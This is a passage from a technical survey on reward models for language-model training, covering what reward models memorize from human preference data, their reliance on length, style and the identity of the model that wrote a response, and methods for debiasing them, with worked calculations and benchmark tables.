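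In the same experiments, a reward model trained on 100,000 quick votes from Chatbot Arena predicted other Arena votes with 69.4% accuracy, the best result for any single dataset, but scored only 58.4 on RM-Bench. Most of the other datasets led to RM-Bench scores between 60 and 74. Training on a dataset can therefore make a reward model good at predicting what visitors choose but leave it poor at telling a correct answer from a well-presented one.

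It is less clear how the curation improved robustness to style. The tests of individual steps report averages over several benchmarks, so they do not show which step helped on the Hard comparisons. Using reward models as filters could also have preserved a bias that those models shared. Liu and colleagues checked the second stage by having people judge a sample of its decisions. The checkers agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of those it reversed. This high agreement makes gross errors unlikely, but it would not reveal a preference for length or formatting that the checkers shared.

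## What reward models memorize from two human preference datasets

A reward model can rank a training pair correctly because it has learned something general or because it has memorized that pair. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) distinguished these cases by training many reward models on different parts of the same data. The pairs that a model ranks correctly only after training on them are often the ones on which its usual shortcuts give the wrong answer.

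### Counterfactual memorization

Their measure compares reward models that trained on a given pair with reward models that did not:

counterfactual memorization = average P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) with the pair in training − average P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) with the pair held out

"Counterfactual" here refers to whether the pair is in the training data, not to an edited response. Suppose models trained on the February pair give the short, correct answer a 0.90 probability of being preferred, and models trained without it give that answer 0.30. Counterfactual memorization is the difference, 0.60. The general patterns in the data favor the long answer, and only training on this pair corrects the order. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.90, the score would be 0.05, because training on the pair would barely change the prediction.

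A score can be high even when both sets of models rank the two responses in the same order. For example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.70 for the chosen response give a score of 0.29. The team therefore also analyzed the two probabilities separately.

For each dataset, 25 reward models were trained on different subsets of the preference pairs. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and held out of the other five. All of one person's pairs were included or held out together, so a model could not learn someone's taste from one conversation and apply it to a held-out one.

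The first dataset, PRISM, comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated the responses on a slider that recorded scores from 1 to 100. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the highest-rated model then wrote two responses to each later message. Verhoeven and colleagues used 57,900 pairs from PRISM. Based on the dataset's counts of conversations and messages, at least two-thirds of these pairs compare responses from different models.

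The second dataset, Community Alignment (COMMUNITY), comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct writes all four candidate responses, usually with an instruction to make them reflect diverse values, and the user picks the best. The memorization experiment used 137,000 pairs from about 770 English-speaking users in India and the United States.

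All the main reward models started from Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters. The team used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, here about 2% of all parameters. They made three passes over the data to make memorization easier to study. Held-out accuracy peaked after one pass, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on COMMUNITY, and fell to 63% and 69% after three. A developer who stops at the peak would probably get less memorization.

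### Which features explain the scores

The team used language models, text classifiers and simple counting tools to annotate every response with 84 features, including length, emotion, politeness, refusals and sycophancy. They added the datasets' information about the users, the strength of each preference and, in PRISM, the model that wrote each response. They then trained a small neural network to predict the memorization score and its two parts from these features, mostly expressed as differences between the chosen and rejected responses.

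Shapley values divide each prediction of this network among the features. Suppose the average prediction is 0.10. Knowing only which models wrote the responses raises it to 0.26, knowing only their lengths raises it to 0.14, and knowing both raises it to 0.34. Model identity adds 0.16 if it is added first and 0.20 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.18. Length adds 0.04 or 0.08, for an average of 0.06. The two values sum to 0.24, the difference between the final prediction and the average prediction.

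The features explained 39% of the variance in memorization on PRISM and 33% on COMMUNITY. They explained more of the variance in the probability with the pair in training (56% and 63%) and with the pair held out (52% and 38%). Some of the unexplained variance must be noise, because each held-out probability is an average over only five models.

The table gives the average size of the Shapley values for the main groups of features. The regression evidently used rescaled targets, so the values measure relative importance, not changes in probability.

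| Feature group | PRISM: in training | PRISM: held out | PRISM: memorization | COMMUNITY: in training | COMMUNITY: held out | COMMUNITY: memorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the response | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | one model only | one model only | one model only |
| Strength of preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
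| Compliance, refusals and similar | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| User information | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Emotion | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

### Memory spent on clear preferences

In PRISM, the strength of a preference is the difference between the two responses' ratings. As this difference grows, the probability that a reward model assigns to the preference rises steadily if the pair was in its training data, but barely changes, except at the extremes, if the pair was held out. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models memorize easy pairs, where they can lower the loss by widening the gap between rewards that are already in the right order. They argue that an ideal reward model would instead use general rules for obvious cases and memorize subtle or controversial ones.

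That interpretation is open to doubt. If the margin hardly affects the held-out probability, large-margin pairs are easy for people but not for these reward models. The PRISM training loss also included the margin, sorted into four levels from 0 to 1. This technique comes from Llama 2, where Meta found that it helped on pairs with a clear difference and hurt on similar ones. Some of the effect may therefore come from the loss itself.

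The COMMUNITY loss had no such term, yet strength of preference was the most important group for memorization there. But COMMUNITY has no ratings, so the team estimated the margin from prompts where several people chose among the same responses. When those people disagree, the training data contain the same two responses with opposite labels. A reward model cannot fit both labels without the chooser's identity as an input, however much it memorizes.

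Memorizing narrow preferences might not help either, because someone who rates one response 62 and another 60 might well reverse the order on a different day.

### The model that wrote the response

The reward models' input doesn't include the name of the model that wrote each response, but they can detect its style. In PRISM, model identity has the largest Shapley values for all three quantities. The reward models' average scores rank the 21 language models much as users do, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85. When a user prefers the response from a generally less popular model, the reward models do much worse on held-out pairs but only moderately worse on pairs they trained on.

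Model identity is a harder case than an apology or a line of bold text, because some language models are better than others. Suppose model A gives the better answer in 75% of its comparisons with model B. A reward model that recognizes only A's style would always give A's answer a probability of 0.75. It would be right on three-quarters of the pairs without using the content, and wrong on every pair where B's answer is better. If one of those pairs is held out of training, the reward model gives B's answer a probability of 0.25. If training on the pair raises this to 0.85, the memorization score is 0.60. For a pair that A wins, a rise from 0.75 to 0.95 gives a score of only 0.20.

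Which model is better also depends on the user and the topic. Kirk and colleagues found that Zephyr-7B ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the reverse. Mistral-7B rose seven places among participants in Africa. A reward model that has learned one overall ranking of language models will miss these differences.

Reward models can also rank language models incorrectly overall. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan et al., 2025) compared the average scores that five reward models gave to language models with the language models' ratings on Chatbot Arena. The two correlated strongly, but a version of Gemma 2 9B trained with SimPO, a preference-optimization method, scored above some models with much higher Arena ratings. The other overrated models had also gone through preference optimization, which may have trained them to produce features that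 reward models score highly.

To correct this, Zhu and colleagues shifted the Gemma model's scores by a constant so that its win rate against GPT-4o-mini matched the rate implied by the Arena ratings. They relabeled the pairs with the shifted scores and retrained the reward models. One Skywork model's Chat score on RM-Bench rose from 68.7 to 73.9, but the average gain on the whole benchmark across the five reward models was only 0.74 points. GPT-4o wrote both responses in most RM-Bench pairs, so the gain suggests a change in how the reward model treats style, not just in how it ranks the models that wrote the responses. The shift corrects only the Gemma model's average score and does not identify which of its responses are bad.

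In best-of-N and reinforcement learning, all the responses come from one policy, so differences in average quality between models do not help in choosing among them. A policy could still earn a higher score by imitating a favored model's style without matching its accuracy. Verhoeven and colleagues did not test this because they did not train policies. Their reward models also did worse on training pairs where one model wrote both responses. This could be because the reward models had lost a useful cue, but Kirk and colleagues note that such responses are more alike and get closer ratings, which would make them harder to rank anyway.

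The importance of model identity also depends on how it is measured. On its own, model identity explained only 2% of the variance in memorization, while strength of preference explained 21%. By the same measure, length and complexity explained almost nothing, even for held-out pairs, where their Shapley values are large.

Shapley values also describe the regression, not the reward models, and the team says its results are associations, not causal estimates. A direct test of whether reward models rely on style would compare their scores for the same content written in two language models' styles. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) report that current high-quality reward models are biased toward model-specific styles.

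### A recruitment wave in COMMUNITY

Information about users matters much more in COMMUNITY than in PRISM, mainly because of one group, people with no education beyond secondary school. The reward models do worse on this group's pairs, especially held-out ones, so memorization is high. Verhoeven and colleagues found that the group didn't differ from other users in English proficiency or choice of topics. It did differ in recruitment, with roughly nine in ten members joining in a second wave. Zhang, Milli and colleagues ran that wave in September and October 2025 to reach groups underrepresented in the first wave, which ran in April and May.

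Verhoeven and colleagues infer that the reward models memorized this trait of the users through their prompts and preferences. The held-out results point to a different explanation. When one second-wave user is held out, about four-fifths of the others are still in the training data. If the models had learned to recognize these users and predict their choices, they should do well on the held-out user, but they do worse. Choices that vary more from person to person, or are noisier, would produce the same results, since a model can fit them only one by one. Education and recruitment wave overlap so much that the regression cannot separate their effects.

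### Length and compliance on unseen pairs

In PRISM, length and complexity matter more than twice as much for held-out pairs as for pairs in training (0.36 against 0.15). The held-out models do better when the chosen response is longer or more complex and worse when it is shorter, and training on the pair reduces the difference. This pattern appears even though Kirk and colleagues told the 21 models to stay within 50 words, partly to keep length from influencing the ratings. In COMMUNITY, the importance of length and complexity also doubles on held-out pairs, but the direction is less clear. More tokens in the chosen response go with better held-out predictions, while more sentences go with slightly worse ones.

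Compliance follows the same pattern in PRISM. The reward models predict a preference more easily when only the chosen response does what the user asked, and they tend to fail when the user preferred a refusal. COMMUNITY contains little evidence about refusals because the two responses differ in compliance in only about 0.01% of pairs.

Sycophancy had little effect overall. The clearest result was that the held-out models did worse when only the chosen response accepted the user's framing without question. A general preference for such responses would have made the models do better.

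In a second analysis, the team trained a sparse autoencoder to find features instead of starting from a list. This network describes each difference between two responses with a few active features, which GPT-5 then put into words. In PRISM, pairs that the models ranked correctly only after training on them tended to have very brief chosen responses, sometimes a single word. In COMMUNITY, the features of different kinds of pairs were harder to tell apart.

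Verhoeven and colleagues show that the models fall back on length and compliance when they have not memorized a pair. They call this overgeneralization, but any general rule, even a sound one, will matter more on unseen pairs, because memorization can override it on the others. Showing that the models give length too much weight would require comparing how often they score the longer response higher with how often people prefer it. Overgeneralization is still plausible, because Singhal and colleagues found that a modest length skew in other open datasets led to a strong preference for longer responses.

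### Larger models and other starting points

Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 3-billion-parameter model from the same Llama family, using 10 subsets instead of 25. The larger model memorized slightly more, and its held-out predictions hardly improved. On PRISM, the same four groups of features mattered most for memorization. This makes it less likely that the results are specific to the smallest model. They draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters.

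The results probably underestimate memorization because the reward models were trained with low-rank adaptation, which most earlier research found memorizes less than training all the weights. Errors in the automatic annotations could also make some features look less important than they are. GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model, labeled refusals and sycophancy, so the weak result for sycophancy may partly reflect poor labels. Model identity and strength of preference in PRISM come from the dataset's own records, so they don't have this problem.

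Both base models also come from one family. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit preferences from their base models, so starting from a different model might lead to reliance on other cues for unfamiliar pairs.

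## Moving debiasing methods from classifiers to preference pairs

Text classifiers also rely on surface cues, and researchers were trying to prevent this well before reward models were widely used. Several of their methods need little more than a list of cues, so they are natural candidates for preference data. Ravuru and Srivastava tried some of them on classifiers in the last two stages of UNMASK, which test whether a model relies on the cues the search found and then try to remove that reliance.

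### Testing whether a classifier relies on a cue

UNMASK starts with a screening test that takes little compute. For each cue, it selects the examples that contain the cue but lack the label the cue usually goes with. If the classifier predicts that label more often on these examples than on examples without the cue, UNMASK runs the rewriting test described earlier, in which GPT-4o edits out the cue without changing the correct label. In a manual audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept their label.

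By this test, the classifier relies on a cue if the edits lower the probability it assigns to the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. When a text contains several cues, GPT-4o normally removes them together, so the drop may overstate each cue's effect.

As Ravuru and Srivastava expected, the test found no reliance on the patterns in two sets of movie reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, where the search had picked out words such as "terrible" and "excellent". Of the 20 patterns, 13 occurred often enough to test, and removing them lowered the probability by less than one percentage point on average.

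The classifier may still rely on these words despite this result. An edited review has to stay negative, so GPT-4o may well replace "terrible" with another negative word. A classifier that depended entirely on negative words would then give the same answer. Edits to the responses that a reward model scores could fail in the same way, for example by replacing "I'm sorry" with "unfortunately".

### Five debiasing methods

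For each cue that passes the test, UNMASK sorts the training examples into groups by label and by whether the cue is present. It then draws equal numbers from each group, so the cue no longer predicts the label. Debiasing methods differ in whether they need such groups and how they use them.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduced Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). A developer trains the whole classifier as usual, then replaces its last layer with one fitted on a small dataset whose groups are the same size. The method assumes that ordinary training has already produced useful features and only given them the wrong weights.

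Product of experts adds a second, simpler model that takes only the cues as input. Training combines the two models' predictions, so learning what the cues already explain does little to reduce the training loss for the main model. After training, the developer uses only the main model.

Just Train Twice (JTT) needs no list of cues. It trains a model once, finds the training examples the model gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on those. It assumes that many of the errors are cases where a cue pointed to the wrong label.

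Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) tracks the loss of each group during training and minimises the largest one instead of the average. LEACE applies a projection to the classifier's internal representation of a text to remove all the information about a cue that a linear model could use.

### Different winners on different tasks

Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch classifiers that rely on shared words. For example, "The judge near the lawyer left" does not imply "The lawyer left", although every word of the second sentence appears in the first. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 52.4%, close to guessing. A version of product of experts that also gives more weight to rare combinations of label and cue raised accuracy to 65.0%, and plain product of experts did almost as well. The difference between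 the two versions is weak evidence that either is better, because there were only three training runs and the standard deviation was 4.4 points.

On HANS, DFR did no better than ordinary training, and it lowered BERT's MNLI score by 3.4 points. LEACE lowered that score by about 15 points. RoBERTa had less room to improve because it already scored 74.5% on HANS after ordinary training, and the best method added 4.1 points.

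The order was very different on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled as toxic or not. A classifier can learn to treat any mention of a group such as Muslims or gay people as a sign of toxicity. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which here is the lowest accuracy among 16 groups, each defined by a label and one of eight identities.

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.0% | 55.7% |
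| DFR | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| DFR groups, whole model retrained | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| Product of experts | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| Product of experts with extra weights | 64.7% | 61.8% |
| LEACE | 65.4% | 64.6% |

With DFR, BERT's average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 91.0%. Its worst-group accuracy was slightly above the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues got with hand-labeled groups, even though UNMASK had no access to the identity labels and its patterns covered only six of the eight identities. JTT is missing because BERT got only about 3% of the training examples wrong, too few to learn from. The main results don't include group DRO.

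Ravuru and Srivastava explain the reversal by arguing that a new last layer can reduce the weight on mentions of an identity but cannot repair the way BERT represents sentence structure. Other work on DFR supports the idea that retraining the last layer is sometimes not enough. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) points out that a network can discard important information before that layer, and improves worst-group accuracy by using features from all layers. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested DFR on medical data and found that the retrained models could still be susceptible to spurious cues.

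The best list of cues also depended on the method. With DFR on CivilComments, UNMASK's patterns scored 71.8%, against 68.2% for a list of single words chosen by their correlation with the label and filtered by the same statistical tests. With product of experts, a list of single words did better, scoring 69.3% against 66.0% for UNMASK's patterns. So a developer can't choose a method for preference data just by looking up which one did best on a classifier.

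### The same methods on pairs

A reward model's last layer is usually linear. It multiplies the language model's representation of the prompt and response, a vector h, by a vector of weights w to get the score. The Bradley–Terry probability is then

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(w · (h⁺ − h⁻))

The inputs to this logistic regression are differences between two responses, so cues are also differences. For length, the cue is how many more words one response has than the other, rather than whether a text has more than 300 words.

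Preference pairs also need fewer groups. A classifier with a binary cue and two labels has four. In a preference pair, the order of the responses doesn't matter, so there are only aligned pairs, in which the chosen response has more of the feature, and conflicting pairs, in which the rejected response has more. Pairs whose responses have equal amounts of the feature can be left unchanged.

To apply DFR, a developer would keep the trained language model fixed, select equal numbers of aligned and conflicting pairs, and refit w. This takes little compute, because the language model processes each response only once and w typically has a few thousand entries.

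In image classification, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) found that missing group labels and too few examples in the smallest groups limited many methods. Both problems should be easy to avoid in preference data when the spurious feature is length. If the longer response wins 60% of the time, a dataset of 100,000 pairs still has about 40,000 conflicting pairs, in which the shorter response wins, and a program can identify them by counting words. Sorting pairs by flattery or false confidence would require a person or a language model, whose own biases could affect the groups.

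Product of experts shows most clearly how debiasing changes the training signal. Suppose again that the longer response wins 60% of the time. A model that sees only which response is longer should give it log-odds of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. The training loss becomes

L = −ln σ(Δr + b)

where Δr is the main reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, and b is 0.405 for an aligned pair and −0.405 for a conflicting one. When Δr is zero, the gradient has a weight of 0.4 on aligned pairs and 0.6 on conflicting pairs. Among 100 pairs, the 60 aligned ones have a total weight of 24, and so do the 40 conflicting ones. Neither group wins, so the main model has no reason to learn that longer is better. In ordinary training, every pair would start with a weight of 0.5, and the totals would be 30 and 20.

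The balance is exact only when Δr is zero. If the reward model learns to separate every pair by two points on quality alone, the totals are about 5.0 for aligned pairs and 6.7 for conflicting pairs, which pushes the model slightly toward shorter responses. In that case, quality already explains why longer responses win, and the length-only model double-counts that advantage.

For JTT, the second round of training would give more weight to pairs that the first reward model ranked wrongly. Group DRO would minimise the larger of the average losses on aligned and conflicting pairs. LEACE would remove linear information about length from the representation before the last layer. It should be fitted to differences between responses, because a score can be uncorrelated with length across a dataset and still favour the longer response to most prompts.

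### Where the analogy breaks down

Preference labels are much noisier than the labels in most classification datasets, which is a particular problem for JTT. Suppose 20% of the labels in 1,000 pairs are wrong, and the first reward model identifies the better response 80% of the time, independently of those errors. It will disagree with the label on 320 pairs, and the label will be wrong in half of them. If JTT gives all 320 pairs five times the normal weight, wrong labels go from 20% to 37% of the total training weight. Group DRO has a similar weakness. If conflicting pairs have noisier labels than aligned ones, their loss will stay high whatever the model does, and the method will keep giving them extra weight.

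Length differences also vary in size, so equal numbers of aligned and conflicting pairs do not guarantee balance. If the chosen response is 200 words longer in the average aligned pair and 50 words shorter in the average conflicting pair, it is 75 words longer on average across all pairs, and a new last layer could learn to use that difference. Singhal and colleagues avoided this by balancing the pairs at each size of length difference. Product of experts can account for size more directly, by using a length-only model whose log-odds depend on it.

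The most serious problem is that length carries some information about quality, as in the leap-year example. The classifier methods treat a cue as irrelevant to the label, which is reasonable when the cue is whether a comment mentions a religion. But removing everything that correlates with length can make the reward model worse at recognizing a complete answer.

### Separating length from quality

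Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained reward models with product of experts. The main expert had about seven billion parameters, and the other was a language model with 560 million, trained at a higher learning rate and with random noise added to its input. They hoped a small model with noisy input would learn little except length. PPO used only the main expert's scores.

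In one experiment, responses became 34% longer during PPO with an ordinary reward model and 14% longer with the debiased one. Human judges preferred responses from the policy trained with the debiased model 57% of the time, counting ties as half. The effect on the reward model itself was less consistent. Across three starting models, the rank correlation between reward score and response length on the evaluation data fell from 0.39 to 0.24, from 0.26 to 0.24 and from 0.18 to 0.14.

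The second expert probably learned more than length. With 7.1-billion-parameter models, it ranked 66.7% of pairs correctly, almost as many as the main expert (67.5%). Nothing in its design limits it to length, and the main expert gets less training signal to learn whatever the second expert learns about real quality. Replacing the second expert with a formula based only on word counts would avoid this.

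*ODIN* (2024) uses one language model with two linear output layers, or heads. One head's scores should correlate with response length and the other's should not, and both contribute to predicting the preference. The developer discards the length head before reinforcement learning. Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that ODIN and the method of Shen and colleagues both fit the sum of a quality score and a length score to the preference labels. The main difference is that ODIN explicitly penalises correlation between its quality score and length.

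*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) measured the drawbacks of such methods. It compared reward models trained on WebGPT in four ways: ordinary training, ODIN, the length balancing of Singhal and colleagues, and the paper's own method, ALBM. Like ODIN, ALBM has a quality head and a length head, but it adds a third head that uses the prompt to set the weight of the length score.

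The pairs were divided into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" subsets by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, so the subsets seem to be roughly the aligned and conflicting pairs. The last column gives the average length of a policy's responses after PPO, which was 198 before it.

| Training method | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, "length-sensitive" | Accuracy, "length-neutral" | Correlation of score with length | Response length after PPO |
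|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% | 0.51 | 261 |
| Length balancing | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% | −0.11 | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% | −0.07 | 206 |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | −0.02 | 228 |

Bu and colleagues conclude that length balancing and ODIN overcorrect, because both methods do worse on prompts where length is a legitimate part of what users want. The subsets can't establish that, since they depend on which response won, not on what the prompt asked for. An annotator who picked a padded answer would also produce a "length-sensitive" pair. Some of the lost accuracy may also reflect test pairs that favor longer responses, as in Singhal and colleagues' experiment.

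ALBM has the best overall accuracy, but length balancing has the best worst-group accuracy, at 55.7%, compared with 53.5% for ALBM and 35.8% for ordinary training. ALBM's score has almost no correlation with length, but the model is 16 points more accurate on the "length-sensitive" pairs, so it evidently still tends to favour the longer of two responses.

Comparisons of the trained policies give some support to the claim of overcorrection. GPT-4o compared each policy with the one from ordinary training. ALBM's policy won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, ODIN's won 28% and lost 31%, and the policy from length balancing won 25% and lost 45%. The length-balancing policy wrote responses less than half as long as those from ordinary training. GPT-4o may itself favour long responses, but ALBM's policy also beat a policy that wrote longer ones. Making the weight on length depend on the prompt is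 therefore promising, although the third head could also learn which prompts lead annotators to reward padding.

### RRM and Crome

Other methods add pairs in which surface cues are little help, so a developer doesn't need to name the cues in advance. *RRM* (2024) aims to separate signals that depend on the prompt from "artifacts" that do not. According to *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), RRM adds comparisons between a response to the prompt and a random response to a different prompt, much like the pairs Singhal and colleagues added.

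*RRM* reports that a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B improved from 80.6% to 84.2% on the original RewardBench. A DPO policy trained with the improved reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 33.5% for a policy trained with the ordinary one. But off-topic responses are easy to recognize, so a model could learn to reject them and still judge by length when both responses are relevant.

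*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method for training reward models to rely less on spurious features. Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or clarity, and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. The reward model trains on the original and the rewrite, with the better version marked as chosen. Crome also matches pairs of answers with an unrelated question and trains the model to score them equally, because neither answers that question.

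Crome then keeps only the new pairs that a baseline reward model ranks incorrectly or with low confidence. This resembles JTT, but the labels come from the direction of the edit, so an apparent ranking error is less likely to reflect an annotator's mistake. The labels still depend on Gemini making the requested edit.

Srivastava and colleagues trained ordinary, RRM and Crome reward models on UltraFeedback, starting from three language models. With the Bradley–Terry loss, Crome's average score on the original RewardBench was 2.0 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's. The largest and most consistent gains were in Safety, at 6.5 to 10.9 points. On Chat Hard, Crome scored lower than RRM for two of the three starting models. The gains therefore can't all be due to less reliance on style, and some probably come from what the model learned about harmful answers from Gemini's rewrites.

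The reWordBench test gives more direct evidence. It changes the RewardBench examples in ways that should not affect which response is better, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. In an experiment where the smaller Gemma 3 27B did the rewriting instead of Gemini, these changes lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 20.6 points, RRM's by 17.9 and Crome's by 17.3. Both methods made the model more robust, but Crome's lead over RRM on the changed examples (67.9% against 64.7%) comes mostly from its higher accuracy on the original examples.

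The gap was wider in best-of-N selection. With 32 responses per prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and RRM's 22% of the time. A larger N gives a reward model more chances to pick a response with an unusual flaw, and Crome's advantage grew with N. However, the comparison doesn't control for the number of extra training pairs, so part of the advantage could come from more data.

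### From discovered biases to repair

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes such a control. It also combines discovery and debiasing for reward models, as UNMASK does for classifiers. The method trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one of two responses higher. To check an explanation, another language model adds the behavior described in it to the lower-scoring response and removes that behavior from the higher-scoring one. If the lower score rises and the higher score falls, the explanation becomes a positive example for further training.

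This training helped, but many explanations still failed the check. For the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, explanations from the best version passed in both directions 48% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-4o without special training.

From 50 response pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six possible biases: padding, polished language, repeating the user's own context, covering more than the user asked, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. To correct these biases, they used GPT-4o to add one of the behaviors to the rejected response in existing Skywork pairs, then trained the reward model on the results. Bharadwaj and colleagues had used the same kind of edit for their five features.

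The table compares three versions of each reward model: the original, one trained further on ordinary preference pairs, and one trained on the same number of edited pairs. JudgeBiasBench is another test of bias, and JudgeBench measures general ability to judge responses.

| Reward model | Extra training | RewardHackBench | Style category of RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
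| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | None | 70.2 | 74.6 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 74.8 | 79.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | Edited pairs | 77.8 | 78.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | None | 70.2 | 72.0 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 76.2 | 75.7 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| | Edited pairs | 78.7 | 75.1 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | None | 76.9 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| | Ordinary pairs | 77.6 | 79.8 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
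| | Edited pairs | 78.0 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

Ordinary pairs alone account for more than half of the improvement on RewardHackBench for every model. The edited pairs did no better than ordinary ones in the benchmark's style category, even though one would expect edits for padding and polish to help most there. The evidence for targeted repair is stronger on JudgeBiasBench, where the edited pairs beat the ordinary ones by 5.3 and 4.4 points for the two older models. For the newer Skywork model, which started from a higher score, the differences on both bias tests are too small to mean much.

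Adding statements of uncertainty only to rejected responses could also do harm, because the reward model could learn to treat every such statement as a sign of a worse response. A forecast with a realistic margin of error is often better than one without. Liu and colleagues found that some reward models already undervalue the caveats in careful legal answers, and this method could make that problem worse.

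### Methods still to be tested

None of these experiments on reward models tests JTT, group DRO or LEACE, but CARD and HARVE are related to LEACE. Liu and colleagues use HARVE to edit a reward model's last layer. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARD, which is designed to split a text's representation into a part that is statistically independent of a known cue and a part that is not. The reward model then uses only the independent part.

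CARD was first tested on question-and-answer pairs in which "Yes, you are right." had been added mostly to correct answers. Across test data that varied how often the phrase went with the correct answer, CARD's worst accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model. In a second test, the pairs were movie-style sentiment labels for shoe reviews, with color and size as the misleading cues. CARD's worst accuracy there was 60%, compared with 31% for the ordinary model. The reward models were small networks built on BERT, and the cues were artificial, so it is unclear how well CARD would work on a large reward model with a bias such as a preference for longer answers.

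A published test of DFR on preference pairs is hard to find, although it would be one of the easiest to run. UNMASK's short programs could sort the Skywork pairs into aligned and conflicting ones for each cue, and refitting the last layer would take little computing power. The test should include counterfactual pairs as well as conflicting ones, because accuracy on conflicting pairs has the same weakness as RM-Bench's Hard score.

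## Tie training with equally good responses

Adding pairs in which neither response is better can also weaken a spurious feature's influence. Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which pairs two responses of equal quality that differ in other ways and marks one as chosen at random. This is meant to make a reward model score equally good answers close together, which the Ties subset of RewardBench 2 tests. The proposal follows from a theory of how reward models and DPO policies come to rely on spurious features.

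### How a spurious weight arises

The theory describes each response by a list of numbers, φ(x, y). Some of them measure quality (the "causal" features) and others measure spurious properties such as length. As in the earlier discussion of DPO, the policy is log-linear in these features:

π(y|x) ∝ exp(w · φ(x, y))

For a preference pair, let Δ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, and let v be the change in the weights since training began. The DPO loss is −ln σ(β v · Δ). An ordinary reward model with linear scores is the special case with β = 1 and starting weights of zero, so the results apply to both DPO and such reward models.

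This loss has no simple solution in general, so Moya and colleagues assume that β v · Δ stays small. For z between −1 and 1, σ(z) differs from ½ + z/4 by less than 0.02. With this approximation, the average gradient is −(β/2)μ + (β²/4)Σv, where μ is the average of Δ and Σ is the matrix of average products of its entries. Setting the gradient to zero gives the learned weights:

v = (2/β) Σ⁻¹ μ

Take one quality feature and one spurious feature, scaled so that each difference has an average square of 1, and let ρ be the average product of the two differences. The weight on the spurious feature is then

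v_s = (2/β) · (μ_s − ρμ_c) / (1 − ρ²)

where μ_c and μ_s are the average differences in quality and in the spurious feature. The paper identifies two channels, one for each term in the numerator. "Mean spurious bias" means that chosen responses have more of the feature on average. "Correlation leakage" means that the feature is correlated with quality.

The second term has a minus sign, so length doesn't get credit for quality in the way the word "leakage" suggests. If chosen responses were better by 0.5 on average but no longer than rejected ones, and ρ were 0.6, the weight on length would be −0.47 in units of 2/β, and the model would learn to penalise length. Better responses tend to be longer in this example, so chosen responses could be better without being longer only if the labels favoured shorter responses among those of equal quality.

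### When the two channels cancel

Theorem 4.1 in the paper states that if either channel is present, the spurious weight is "generically" not zero. A small calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much depends on that word. Write the average differences as μ = (m, ρm + b). Here ρm is the extra length that comes with better quality, and b is any extra length beyond that. In units of 2/β, the weights are

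quality: m − ρb / (1 − ρ²)

length: b / (1 − ρ²)

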